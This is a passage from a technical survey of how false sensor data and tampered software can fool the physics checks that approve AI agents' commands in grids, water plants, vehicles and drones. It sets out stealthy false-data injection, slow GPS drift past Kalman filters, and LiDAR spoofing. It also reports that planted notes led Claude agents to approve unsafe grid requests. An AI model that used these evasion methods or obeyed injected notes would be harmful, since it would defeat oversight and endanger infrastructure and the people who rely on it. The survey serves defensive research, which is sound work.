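Suppose the water tank, with its limit of 90%, is again 70% full. The sensor correctly reads 70%, and an agent proposes to add 30 percentage points. This time an attacker has altered the checking program so that it counts only half of any fill larger than 20 points. The program predicts 85% and approves the command, and the tank fills to 100%. Better or additional sensors would not prevent this, because the 70% reading is already correct, and a physical watermark would only confirm that the reading is live.

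The residual doesn't give a warning before the damage either. Suppose the plant usually adds 5 points at a time. The altered program predicts those fills correctly, so the residuals stay close to zero for months and the operators have good reason to trust the model. The first large fill then produces a residual of 15 points. With live readings, the residual does reveal the tampering, which it wouldn't if an attacker replayed old readings, but only once the tank is full. If Albright is right that the engineers whom fast16 targeted never tested a real device, they had no live readings to compare with the simulation.

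This also differs from a model with wrong entries, such as the line ratings in Rafy's grid, which an engineer can look up and correct. In the altered tank program, the level, the limit and the size of the fill are all correct on the screen, and the error is in a calculation that few operators would inspect. Rafy's guarantee depends on a trusted base that includes the checking program, so it doesn't apply once an attacker can change that program.

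### Verifying the software that runs

Antivirus software would have been a poor defence. A copy of fast16's main component sat for nearly a decade on VirusTotal, a public service that scans files with many antivirus products. When SentinelOne published its report, only one of those products flagged the file, and with limited confidence.

Symantec recommends that organisations regularly list the drivers loaded on their computers, investigate any that are unsigned or unfamiliar, and block unapproved programs. Symantec doesn't know whether a modern version of fast16 exists, and the old driver doesn't run on Windows 7 or later.

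Comparing a checking model's installed program with the supplier's original can miss an attack like fast16, which made its changes while the computer was loading the program, so the copy on the disk could remain genuine. The verification therefore has to cover the code in memory and the operating system. It should also run from outside the machine being checked, because a tool on an infected machine gets its information through the operating system that the attacker has changed.

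### Recomputing with independent code

A second calculation helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. For the tank, a separately written program on a clean machine would predict 100%, and the 15-point gap would show that one of the two was wrong. The programs need different code, so that the same alteration doesn't work on both, and separately managed machines, with different administrators and passwords and no shared folders. Both conditions matter because fast16 targeted two competing simulation programs and spread between machines through ordinary administration features. The second program should also keep its own copy of the limits, so that changing one limit doesn't affect both.

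The operator then has to decide what happens when the two disagree. If a command needs approval from both, an attacker has to corrupt both programs to get a bad command approved, but only one to get a good command blocked. That may be a poor tradeoff for a tank of cooling water. Three programs and a majority vote would protect against both errors as long as only one program is corrupt, but someone would have to write and maintain the third. The extra computation is small for a check like Rafy's and much larger for one that calls a language model.

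Two untampered programs also seldom give exactly the same result, because they simplify the physics in different ways. An alarm for disagreement therefore needs some tolerance, and an attacker can hide a change within it. None of this protects against false measurements, which would affect both programs equally.

Recomputation is harder for a learned checker. Running the same trained parameters through separately written software would reveal a change to the program but not to the parameters. A separately trained model would be more independent, but two trained models are likely to disagree on some ordinary cases, so a disagreement is weaker evidence that someone has tampered with either.

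### Comparing predictions with physical tests

The remaining defence is to compare the prediction with real results. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Livermore, Los Alamos labs complete first 3-D simulation of full-system nuclear weapon* describes how the US weapons laboratories combine simulation with precision experiments and data from past nuclear tests. To go unnoticed, a falsified program would have to match those data too. An organisation that relies on simulation alone has no such data to check against, which presumably made such an organisation an attractive target for fast16.

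Engineers at a plant can run a similar check with its own records. They give the checking program the starting conditions and commands from past operations and compare its predictions with what the sensors recorded afterwards. They can repeat this after every software update without touching the equipment. The altered tank program would pass this test on a thousand 5-point fills, so engineers would need a record of a larger one, such as a 25-point fill, to expose it. The test set therefore has to include large actions and actions that end close to a limit. Most plants have few records of those because operators avoid them, and deliberately making new ones on live equipment carries some of the risk the check is meant to prevent. It is safer to collect them on a test rig or while the plant is shut down for maintenance.

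## False measurements in a power grid run with an AI agent

A power grid has more meters than its operators need, and control centres use the extra readings to catch false ones. When an AI agent proposes commands for the grid, the model that checks them starts from an estimate of the network's state based on these readings. Three computer scientists proved in 2009 that an attacker who knows the network well can falsify this estimate without setting off the usual alarm for false readings. In an August 2026 test involving AI agents, a physics model stopped every unsafe command, but the test assumed the readings were genuine. In another test that November, deliberately false readings got nearly all unsafe commands past a similar check.

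### How a control centre estimates the state of the grid

Operators want to know the state of the network, because they can work out the flow of power on every line from it. In the simplified linear model that many studies use, the state is one number for each connection point, the phase angle of its voltage. Most meters measure power instead, so a program called a state estimator computes the angles from their readings. The model is

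*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of readings, *x* is the list of unknowns and *e* is the list of small meter errors. *H* is a table of numbers set by the network's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. There are more readings than unknowns, so no state fits them all perfectly. The estimator picks the state *x̂* that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between *z* and *Hx̂*, giving accurate meters more weight.

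The program then checks the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*. If its overall size exceeds a threshold, the program reports bad data. It then typically removes the reading with the largest residual and estimates again. Operators set the threshold based on the meters' normal errors, and this choice also determines how often the program raises a false alarm.

Suppose the only unknown is the flow *x* on one line. Two meters, one at each end, should both read *x*. A third meter measures the total flow on this line and an identical line beside it, so it should read 2*x*. The readings are 10, 10 and 20, which fit a flow of 10 exactly. If the three meters count equally, the best estimate is (first reading + second reading + 2 × third reading) / 6. The table shows what happens when somebody falsifies one, two or all three readings.

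| False readings | Readings | Estimated flow | Size of the residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10, 10, 20 | 10 | 0 |
| First | 16, 10, 20 | 11 | 5.5 |
| First and second | 13, 13, 20 | 11 | 3.5 |
| All three | 13, 13, 26 | 13 | 0 |

### False readings that fit the equations

The last row is a small case of a theorem that Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved for any network in the linear model. Suppose an attacker adds false amounts *a* to the readings, and *a* equals *Hc* for some list of numbers *c*. The estimate then moves by exactly *c*, and the residual stays as it was:

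(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

In the example, *c* is 3 and the false amounts are 3, 3 and 6. The new readings describe a state that the network could be in, so they look normal. Real meters have errors, so the residual is never quite zero, but adding the false amounts doesn't change its size. If the genuine readings pass the test, the false ones pass too. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the test would then reject genuine readings just as often.

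Dán and Sandberg (2010) point out in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems* that power engineers had long known that residuals miss certain errors. Liu and colleagues measured how much access an attacker needs to exploit this weakness. In a simulated network with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, an attacker who wanted to shift one chosen unknown by a chosen amount needed false readings from only 10 meters in most cases.

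### What the attacker has to know and reach

The theorem assumes that the attacker knows *H*. *H* changes whenever a line fails or goes out of service for maintenance, and normally only the power company's control centre has the current version. The attacker must also be able to change every reading that the false state affects, and many of the meters are in guarded substations.

Liu and colleagues stated both requirements from the start, but they later judged the danger to be less severe. In 2009 they warned of "catastrophic impacts". In the longer journal version under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) concluded that practical constraints strictly limit the attacks, which "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids". They added that experienced operators might notice something odd.

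Real grids don't follow a linear model, but false measurements calculated from one can still get past the error checks in real control-centre software. Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) showed this in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, using software with a nonlinear estimator connected to a virtual network of 14 substations. They tried to change the apparent flow on a line with a nominal flow of 260 megawatts. When they falsified only that line's reading, the software detected errors above 30 megawatts and discarded the reading. When they also changed six other readings to match, it accepted an error of 150 megawatts without reporting bad data. At 200 megawatts, the estimator no longer found a solution.

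The attack did affect a separate part of the software, which warns operators what would happen if a piece of equipment failed. At 150 megawatts, it gave 27 warnings instead of the usual 2. Those warnings might make an operator suspicious, or might lead them to correct a problem that doesn't exist.

In *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack on Power System State Estimation*, Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015) simulated the physical damage, also using the nonlinear equations. They found that an attacker could overload transmission lines while making only moderate changes to the apparent demand.

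The objection about access is harder to answer. Teixeira and colleagues gave their attacker detailed knowledge of the network and access to five substations, and they admit that such an attacker could probably do worse things. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) warns that studies can overstate an attack's reach if they ignore restricted access, because the false readings have to stay consistent with all the readings the attacker can't alter. But Dán and Sandberg note that substations often send their data unencrypted and that control systems are increasingly linked to office networks. One device usually collects all the readings in a substation, so an attacker who takes over that device gets them all. The mathematics is solid, but all of these results come from simulated networks, and it remains uncertain how easily anyone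 could get the necessary access to a real one.

### Protecting selected meters

The theorem also suggests protecting some of the meters as a defence. If the attacker in the three-meter example can't alter the third meter, which still reads 20, any false value on the other two leaves a residual. One protected meter is enough because there is only one unknown.

*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (2010) proved that, in the linear model, operators can detect every attack of this kind if and only if they protect a set of basic measurements. According to Dán and Sandberg, this takes one meter for each unknown, chosen so that those meters alone would determine the state. With fewer, some false state always leaves all the protected readings unchanged. Rafy tested TwinGridShield on a grid with 14 connection points. One is the reference for the angles, which leaves 13 unknowns,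 so full protection would take 13 meters.

Large networks have hundreds of unknowns, and meters capable of encryption were rare when Dán and Sandberg wrote, so they worked out how best to use a smaller budget. Their algorithms repeatedly find the attacks that need the fewest false readings and choose to protect the meters that occur in most of them. The operator can aim to make the easiest target harder to attack or to raise the average difficulty across all targets. Encrypting the link from a substation protects many readings at once, so full protection requires encrypting fewer substations than individual meters. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) offers a similar step-by-step method and extends it to deciding where to install secure phasor units, which measure voltage angles directly.

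Adding ordinary meters helps less. Teixeira and colleagues calculated that if their network had every possible meter, an attacker would need to falsify more readings for each target but could still attack every target that was vulnerable before. Encryption does not stop a tampered meter from sending false readings.

### How many false sensors an estimator can correct

Meter protection requires the operator to know which readings are genuine. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, asked how many false sensors an estimator can cope with when it doesn't know which ones they are. They proved that the number is always less than half. If half or more of the sensors may be false, no method of calculation can guarantee the true state. For almost all systems with *p* sensors, the best possible estimator can correct

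⌈*p*/2 − 1⌉

false ones, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is one sensor out of three, or four out of ten.

The third row of the table, with readings of 13, 13 and 20, shows why. Either the flow is 13 and the third meter is false, or the flow is 10 and the first two are. If two meters may be false, both explanations fit the readings, and there is no way to determine from the data which is true. In general, an estimator can correct *q* false sensors only if any two different states would give different readings on more than 2*q* sensors.

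The residual in that row is 3.5, so the operator would still get an alarm. Detecting false data is easier than correcting it. A model that approves or blocks commands can abstain when the alarm goes off, though this may block a command that the grid needs.

The proof assumes that the system is linear, that the estimator knows its equations exactly, and that the genuine sensors have no noise. It also assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout but can make them report anything. The estimator may combine readings from several time steps, and for almost all systems it reaches the maximum once it has as many time steps as there are unknowns.

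A power grid can fall far below this maximum because each meter's reading depends on only a few nearby points. In the network that Teixeira and colleagues studied, an attacker needed only three or four false readings to change a targeted measurement without leaving a residual, for about a third of the measurements. The network has more than a hundred measurements, but under Fawzi and colleagues' condition, an estimator that uses readings from a single moment is guaranteed to correct only one false reading.

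### TwinGridShield

Engineers who connect language models to grid software have largely settled on one design, in which the language model plans and explains, established programs do the calculations, and a separate check determines which outputs are released. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, a 2026 tutorial by Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, describes this design, and Rafy's TwinGridShield (August 2026) follows it.

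The agent can choose from four kinds of command: change a generator's output, open a line, cut off some customers' supply, or do nothing. TwinGridShield checks that the command has the right form before predicting its effect. Rafy gives the example of a tampered work order that tells the agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The command is well formed, but it could overload other lines or cut off part of the network.

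TwinGridShield stopped all 421 unsafe commands in the 500 attacked trials, which made up half of the experiment. No language model took part; a random generator chose the commands, with an 84% chance of picking an unsafe one in the attacked trials and a 6% chance in the others. A check of the commands' form alone would have let all 421 through. A filter that searched the agent's text for signs of an injected instruction let 210 through, because it missed disguised instructions and those hidden in retrieved procedures. Over all 1,000 trials, TwinGridShield rejected 461 commands, 330 of them for overloading a line, 66 for splitting the network and 65 for cutting off too much supply.

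The 84% is a setting that Rafy chose, so the trial doesn't measure how easily planted text can steer a real agent. The fall from 421 to 0 doesn't measure safety in a real grid either, because the same model both checked and scored the commands.

The more informative test used a simulated grid that no longer matched the model. The table gives the share of unsafe commands that the check approved at three sizes of error.

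| Size of the error | Random errors in the load readings | True line ratings below the modelled ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

The percentage for the load readings is the largest possible error, and each point on the network got its own random value. Rafy left out trials in which the altered grid was already unsafe before any command. The ratings were artificial because the test grid comes without suitable ones.

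Neither kind of error was chosen by an attacker, who would pick errors that add up. The ratings column is probably the better guide to an attack, because in a linear model overrating a line affects the check in much the same way as under-reporting its flow. But those figures measure the effect of wrong entries in the model, not the effect of false measurements.

Rafy's guarantee doesn't cover false measurements, because the trusted base includes the state estimate. Suppose the line in the three-meter example can carry 15 and its true flow is 13. An agent proposes to raise a generator's output, which would add 4 to the flow and overload the line. If an attacker has changed the readings from 13, 13 and 26 to 10, 10 and 20, the residual is still zero. The model predicts a flow of 14, so the check approves the command. TwinGridShield also keeps a log in which any later change to an entry is detectable,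 but this approval would look ordinary in the log.

Other checks for grid agents can also miss false measurements. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant for a digital twin of the Greek transmission network. The assistant may use only approved tools and a limited number of steps, it needs an operator's consent for anything with side effects, and every number it shows must come from the underlying programs. These four rules held in all 1,416 runs with four language models, including runs with adversarial inputs. None of the rules tests whether a measurement is true, so a number can come from the right program and still depend on a false reading.

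*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) deals with a different error, in which the agents produce false forecasts, estimates or commands. Its learned checker finds these by comparing them with the measurements and a linear grid model, so it relies on the measurements too. Of 257 episodes in which Bahi and Masrur put errors into the forecasts and state estimates, only 3 led to an unsafe action. They did not choose those errors to get a particular harmful command approved, so the low count may not mean that a grid tolerates false data well.

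### A test with deliberately false readings

Xia published such a test in November 2026, and wrote that nobody had yet studied how physics checks for AI agents behave on corrupted data. The test used a simulated local network with 123 connection points and 26 solar installations. Solar power raises the voltage on a network like this, so operators sometimes cap the installations' output. Each case is a request to raise the cap for a group of two to five installations, and the request is safe if the voltage stays at or below 105% of its nominal value everywhere. Rafy's model had scored its own decisions, which Xia avoided by keeping the simulated "true" grid separate from the operator's model.

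The attacker knows the operator's model and measurements, and controls the readings that the solar installations send through a vendor's cloud service, but can't alter those from the utility's own sensors or the customers' smart meters. Such an attack seems more plausible than a break-in at several substations. Xia cites a 2025 study that found 46 vulnerabilities in the solar inverters and cloud platforms of three large vendors.

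Few other meters measure what the solar installations report, so the estimator mostly follows their readings. If an installation reports a false power output, typically only about 1% of the error appears in that reading's residual. Unlike in the three-meter example, false values can therefore get past the alarm without fitting the equations exactly.

Xia tested a counterpart of TwinGridShield that used the full nonlinear equations and had an added residual test. Under attack, it approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Without the residual test, it would have approved at least as many. The test deliberately used only requests close to the voltage limit, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often a check would fail in everyday operation. But operators most need a check on commands close to a limit.

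Xia's remedy is to test the command against readings that reach the operator by another route. This test doesn't require knowing whether the voltage estimate is false. Suppose the false estimate puts the voltage at 103%, and the model predicts that lifting the cap will add 1.5 points. The ordinary check gives 104.5%, so the command passes. A smart meter at the same place reads 104.2%, and adding 1.5 points gives 105.7%, so the command fails the second check.

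The check takes four such readings, at the points where the command would raise the voltage most. It doesn't select the points with the highest estimated voltage, because an attacker could lower the estimate at the critical point to keep it off the list. To test for errors in the operator's records, such as an installation listed on the wrong phase, the operator can also raise the cap by a quarter or half of the requested amount and compare the actual change in voltage with the predicted one.

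This check reduced the share of unsafe requests approved from 95% to 3.1%, but it also refused 22% of the safe requests, all of them within 1% of the limit. Giving the four smart-meter readings to the state estimator instead worked less well. When Xia tuned both methods to refuse the same number of safe requests, the estimator approved 32% of the unsafe ones and the separate check approved 8%. Presumably the estimator blended the four genuine readings with the false ones.

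Xia then designed attacks against each check. One worked because the model calculated the rise in voltage partly from the output that the installations reported, so Xia calculated it from the operator's caps instead. The adapted attacks still got 20% of unsafe requests past the separate check and 78% past the estimator with the extra readings. The 20% is the better estimate of how often an attacker who knows the defence would get past the separate check. It still depends on the smart meters being genuine, so they have become part of the trusted base.

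In the last part of the study, Claude models acted as the agent. They often compared the estimate with the smart meters without being told to. But a planted note or a wrong phase label could lead them to approve unsafe requests, and the separate check blocked nearly all of these when Xia enforced it. When the models could call the check as a tool, they did so in 93 to 100% of runs. Making it compulsory didn't reduce violations, because the remaining ones were requests that the check itself had wrongly approved.

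## Spoofed sensors in vehicles and drones

A grid's state estimator mostly compares readings from many meters at one moment. A vehicle can also compare each new position reading with the position expected from its recent motion. Cars, ships, aircraft and drones get much of their position data from satellite navigation systems such as GPS. An attacker can spoof these systems by transmitting false signals that the receiver accepts as genuine.

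A model that checks a drone's actions would depend on sensor data, so false signals could cause it to approve an unsafe action. If a drone is 60 metres from a no-fly zone but false signals make it appear to be 100 metres away, the model will approve an AI agent's proposal to fly 80 metres towards the zone.

### How a vehicle checks a position fix

Vehicles commonly combine their position sensors in a Kalman filter, a program that keeps a running estimate of the position and of how uncertain that estimate is. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found this design in 14 of 18 recent robotics papers on the subject. The filter repeats four steps:

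1. It predicts the current position from the last estimate and from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and turning.
2. When a position fix arrives, it computes the residual.
3. It rejects the fix if the residual is too large for the known uncertainties.
4. Otherwise it moves its estimate part of the way towards the fix.

Let *P* be the variance of the prediction's error and *R* the variance of the fix's error. Along a single direction, the filter rejects a fix if

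(fix − prediction)² / (*P* + *R*) > threshold

The usual threshold is 3.84, which a genuine fix exceeds about 5% of the time. If the filter accepts the fix, it moves its estimate by a fraction *P* / (*P* + *R*) of the residual, so it follows the fix more closely when its own prediction is uncertain.

Suppose the prediction is typically off by 3 metres and the fix by 4. Then *P* is 9, *R* is 16, and their sum is 25. The filter rejects any fix more than 9.8 metres from the prediction and moves its estimate 36% of the way from the prediction towards any fix it accepts.

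### Why a slow drift gets through

A false fix that suddenly puts this vehicle 90 metres away scores 324, and the filter rejects it. Real interference is often this crude. On 29 January 2026, ships near Los Angeles appeared to jump between positions, and one container ship's reported speed briefly passed 100 knots (Haley and Goward, 2026, *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*). The cause was probably a GPS test, not an attack, and all the affected ships reached port.

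Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, searched the tracks of more than 367,000 ships for such impossible movements. They found 31 areas with persistent anomalies between late November 2024 and early February 2025, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. This kind of search would probably miss a smooth drift that looked like ordinary sailing.

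A gradual drift would pass the filter's test. A false fix 5 metres from the prediction scores only 1, so the filter accepts it and moves its estimate by 1.8 metres. The next prediction starts from that wrong estimate, and the next false fix can lie 5 metres beyond that prediction. After 50 fixes, all of which pass the test, the estimate is 90 metres off, the same distance as the sudden jump.

*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) derives a general form of this for drones. The residual can't exceed a bound set by the filter's existing error and the size of the disturbance, so small enough false fixes still pass the monitor. The filter's motion model is also simpler than the drone's real flight, and the threshold presumably has to allow for the difference.

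A tighter threshold slows the drift but doesn't stop it. If the filter in the example rejected every fix more than 5 metres from the prediction, the maximum drift speed it accepts would fall by about half, but it would also reject nearly a third of genuine fixes instead of one in twenty.

False alarms are also a practical difficulty. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey, describes phone software that compares satellite fixes with readings from inertial sensors. The software's designers set its threshold based on the false alarm rate they want, but they conceded that keeping this rate low was a challenge. Another phone study had few false alarms, but its method was never tested on spoofed signals.

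*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) found that a monitor that smooths a drone's residuals over time can catch a slow drift. The threshold was meant to give false alarms in 5% of runs without an attack. One of the ten held-out runs gave a false alarm, but ten runs are too few to show the true rate. After an alarm, the paper uses absolute anchors, which are position references that the false signal doesn't affect, to recover the drone's true position.

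### The harm an undetected attacker can still do

Counting the attacks a detector catches, the usual way to rate it, is useless against an adaptive attacker who always stays below its threshold. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed instead measuring how far such an attacker can push the system per unit of time and how long operators can expect to wait between false alarms. A good detector allows only a small push and seldom raises false alarms.

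They compared two kinds of test. One looks at each residual separately, like the filter's test above. The other keeps a running total *S*:

new *S* = max(0, *S* + |residual| − allowance)

The allowance is slightly more than the average residual in normal operation, so the total *S* stays near zero when nothing is wrong. Small deviations that persist add up until *S* passes a threshold and sets off the alarm. An attacker who knows the allowance can still avoid the alarm by keeping the residuals at or below it, but can do less harm that way.

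Urbina and colleagues tried both on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one stage, a false acidity reading kept an acid pump running, and water below pH 5 would have damaged the filters and pipes. A simple model with the running total caught every ordinary attack they launched. But when they gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, the attacker could get the water below pH 5 undetected against all three models learned from the plant's data. This took more than five minutes against the most detailed model and less than three against the other two.

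In another stage, the attacker reported a water level that rose more slowly than the real one. The tank would overflow once the hidden error reached 0.3 metres. The test on single residuals prevented an overflow only if the threshold was so low that false alarms became very frequent. The running-total test prevented it at a setting that gave one false alarm about every 170 minutes.

Urbina and colleagues consider about eight false alarms a day tolerable. They estimated that rate from eight hours of normal operation, which would contain only about three false alarms. A person can look at an alarm and dismiss it, but if every alarm also stopped an AI agent's command, some of those eight would block legitimate commands. Urbina and colleagues also found false sensor readings easier to hide than false commands to the equipment, because an attacker can't predict exactly how the plant will respond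 to a command.

### Spoofing a car that combines several sensors

A second source of position data should limit the drift, because it keeps pulling the estimate towards the true position. If the filter in the example also received genuine positions from a laser scanner, weighted equally with the satellite fixes, the same false fixes could never move its estimate more than 5 metres off. Many engineers therefore regarded combining sensors as a practical defence against GPS spoofing.

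In 2020, Shen and colleagues tested whether combining sensors protects a self-driving car from false GPS signals. They used the positioning software of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system then in use in Chinese robotaxis. The software combined GPS, inertial sensors and a laser scanner that matched the car's surroundings to a detailed map. They first looked for the largest sideways error that false GPS could cause at each point of a recorded drive. The error was less than 50 centimetres in 71% of cases. A car has to drift at least 90 centimetres to leave the road, so the combination protected it most of the time.

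In a few cases the error passed two metres and grew exponentially, which Shen and colleagues call the take-over effect. When sensor noise had increased the uncertainty of the filter's estimate, the filter gave the false GPS more weight. The estimate then moved so far that the laser scanner's correct positions failed the outlier test meant to remove false data, and the filter rejected them.

The attack waited for such moments. On six recorded drives, given two minutes and the best settings for each drive, it produced an error large enough to leave the road in at least 97% of attempts and one large enough to reach the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. When the attacker had to find the settings beforehand, the averages fell to 84.2% and 80.7%, respectively. These rates come from recorded sensor data and assume an attacker who follows the car and tracks its position precisely.

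The car's obstacle detection wouldn't have helped, since it looked for objects and didn't check whether the car had left its lane. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes using cameras that detect lane markings as a separate check on sideways errors. This works only where the road has visible markings, and it adds the camera to the components that must be trusted. With only two sources, the software also can't be certain which one is false when they disagree, because no estimator can correct for false data from half its sensors.

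### A Romanian airliner and a container ship

Airliners carry good sensors that don't depend on satellites, but their navigation systems don't always give those sensors priority. *Effects of manipulated GNSS* (2025), a paper from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, warns that some systems may adopt a false satellite position even while the inertial and radio-based positions are valid and accurate.

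On 2 December 2025, a Dan Air Airbus A319 was descending towards Bacău in Romania when its GPS receivers reported faults several times. According to *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, a preliminary notice from BEA, the French accident investigation agency, the navigation system still showed high accuracy although the aircraft was about 4 nautical miles to the right of the localizer, the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline. The crew tried to rejoin the beam and got a terrain warning. They climbed to about 11,000 feet, asked air traffic control for headings to the runway, and landed.

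After an internal inquiry, the airline blames GPS spoofing, according to the Romanian news outlet Desteptarea. The country's safety authority has opened a separate investigation. The notice lists proximity to the ground among the events, so the terrain warning may well have been correct.

In its predictive mode, an aircraft's terrain warning system compares the satellite position with the terrain ahead, much as a checking model compares a predicted state with a limit. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, says a false position can set off unwarranted warnings or suppress necessary ones. In a 2024 report posted online by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, a workgroup called the degraded warning system the greatest safety concern about GPS spoofing. The system doesn't work correctly after spoofing, even if the genuine signal returns, and the workgroup found the number of false alerts "astounding".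 A crew that has heard many false alerts may be slow to react to a real one.

The main fallback is older equipment on the ground. When aircraft reported spoofing during satellite-guided approaches to one runway at Delhi, crews used contingency procedures. The aviation minister said traffic on the runways with conventional radio aids was unaffected (News On AIR, *Civil Aviation Minister Informs Rajya Sabha of GPS Spoofing Near IGI Airport*, 2025).

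The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. According to *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025), the ship-tracking company Pole Star Global concluded that fake signals had given the crew a wrong position. The word "confirms" is too strong, since this is an outside analysis of tracking data. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the ship's operator had not publicly confirmed the cause.

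Later that month, the EU naval centre MSCIO (2025) advised ships in areas with interference to consider traditional, non-electronic navigation. A navigator can work out a ship's position without satellites by taking bearings on landmarks, although this is slower and less precise.

### Hidden obstacles and ghost walls

Many self-driving cars find obstacles with a laser scanner, or LiDAR, which sends out pulses of light and times their return. An attacker who shines a laser at the scanner can add false reflections or hide real ones. Until recently, researchers had shown this only at short range and at walking pace.

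Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, moved the tests to a private road. A person drove a car with a LiDAR scanner on its roof at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while the attackers attacked the scanner from the roadside. At 60 km/h, the object-recognition software missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance. Without the attack, the software detected the pedestrian every time when the car was between 40 and 20 metres away.

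They then attacked a small vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. The vehicle had no separate model to approve its actions, but the two results correspond to the two errors an approval check can make.

| Attack | Top speed | Without the attack | Under attack | Corresponding error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hide an inflatable car | 5 km/h | Stopped 7 metres short | Drove into it | False approval |
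| Add a ghost wall | 15 km/h | Kept driving | Stopped for as long as the attack lasted | False block |

No self-driving car has crashed at 60 km/h in these tests. In the high-speed runs, the scanner's data was wrong for long enough to cause a crash, but only the slow runs showed self-driving software acting on such data. Sato and colleagues think a crash at speed is very likely feasible, but commercial robotaxis may have defences that Autoware lacks.

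According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on self-driving vehicles, hiding an object leads to a collision only if the laser scanner dominates the combined sensor data and the attack continues with little interruption close to the target. Creating a ghost wall is less demanding, since Sato and colleagues expect a few false scans to be enough to cause hard braking.

### Authenticating the laser's own light

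Some newer scanners vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats the ghost wall attack because the attacker can't predict where the scanner is pointing. Some also mark their pulses with a pattern and discard returns that don't match it. Manufacturers introduced this to stop scanners from interfering with each other, but it also works as signal authentication.

Sato and colleagues tested spoofing attacks on laser scanners that mark their pulses as a defense. On two scanners, the best earlier attack could erase at most about 20% of the points in the targeted area. An adapted attack that used partial knowledge of the scanners' timing erased 100% on one and 96% on the other. A third scanner's pattern was so simple that even the earlier attack worked. A more complex pattern would need more laser power, which could endanger people's eyes or shorten the scanner's range.

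On the road, the adapted attack succeeded 100% of the time at distances beyond 40 metres, but it looks weaker at closer range. Between 30 and 20 metres, it hid the pedestrian only half the time at 60 km/h. The software missed the pedestrian about as often at that distance with no attack, so the result reflects the object recognition as much as the authentication.

Authentication also can't help when the false return is the scanner's own light. *MirrorDrift* (2026) used a moving mirror to create ghost points from genuine pulses. The attack targets robots and vehicles that work out their position from laser scans. On a recent car scanner with built-in protection against interference, it caused position errors of up to 6.03 metres.

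Comparing the readings with those from a different kind of sensor is more likely to work against such attacks. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) shows that laser spoofing can mislead positioning based on laser scans, even in streets and buildings with plenty of distinctive features. Its defence compares the movement computed from the scans with the movement that inertial sensors measure. This detected the spoofing and reduced the resulting drift. An outsider can't alter inertial sensors with a false laser or satellite signal, but the sensors' small errors build up, so they can't replace the scanner for long.

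They also don't detect obstacles, so this comparison can't reveal a hidden pedestrian. Cameras and radar could, but Sato and colleagues consider current combinations of sensors far from sufficient because the software relies so heavily on the laser. A second laser scanner may add little, since each scanner on a car usually covers a different area. Attackers can also deceive cameras, including those of robots that predict future images. Hatami and colleagues warn that generative models can now produce physically consistent laser scans that get past standard anomaly detectors.

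The attack that hides objects leaves a conspicuous random pattern, which Sato and colleagues think software could recognise. But *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) points out that the jammed scan contains almost nothing from which to rebuild the scene, and uses the scanner's fuller raw signal instead. Until such methods are proven on the road, Sato and colleagues suggest that a car should at least slow down when its scans look jammed. Slowing down makes a collision less deadly, but it also lets anyone who can jam the scanner slow the car.

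## Small changes to the data behind a forecast

A learned forecaster can go badly wrong even when every reading is nearly right. It may react far more strongly to some combinations of small changes than to others, and an attacker looks for the ones that cause strong reactions. The idea came from image recognition, where slight changes to a picture could make a neural network misidentify it. By contrast, the false readings that deceive a grid's state estimator or a vehicle's position filter describe a situation that doesn't exist, such as a lightly loaded line.

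Forecasts matter in an approval check when an action's safety depends on what happens later. If an agent asks to charge a fleet of buses this evening, for example, the right decision depends on how much power everyone else will use then.

### How a small change becomes a large error

A forecaster uses a window of recent readings to predict values for some period ahead. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) trained one for a single electricity customer. It uses the last 84 hours of consumption to predict the next 12, and the window moves forward one step with each new reading. On ordinary data, its predictions were off by an average of 6.5%.

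An adversarial perturbation adds a small amount to some or all of the true readings:

altered reading = true reading + change, with the size of the change ≤ a limit

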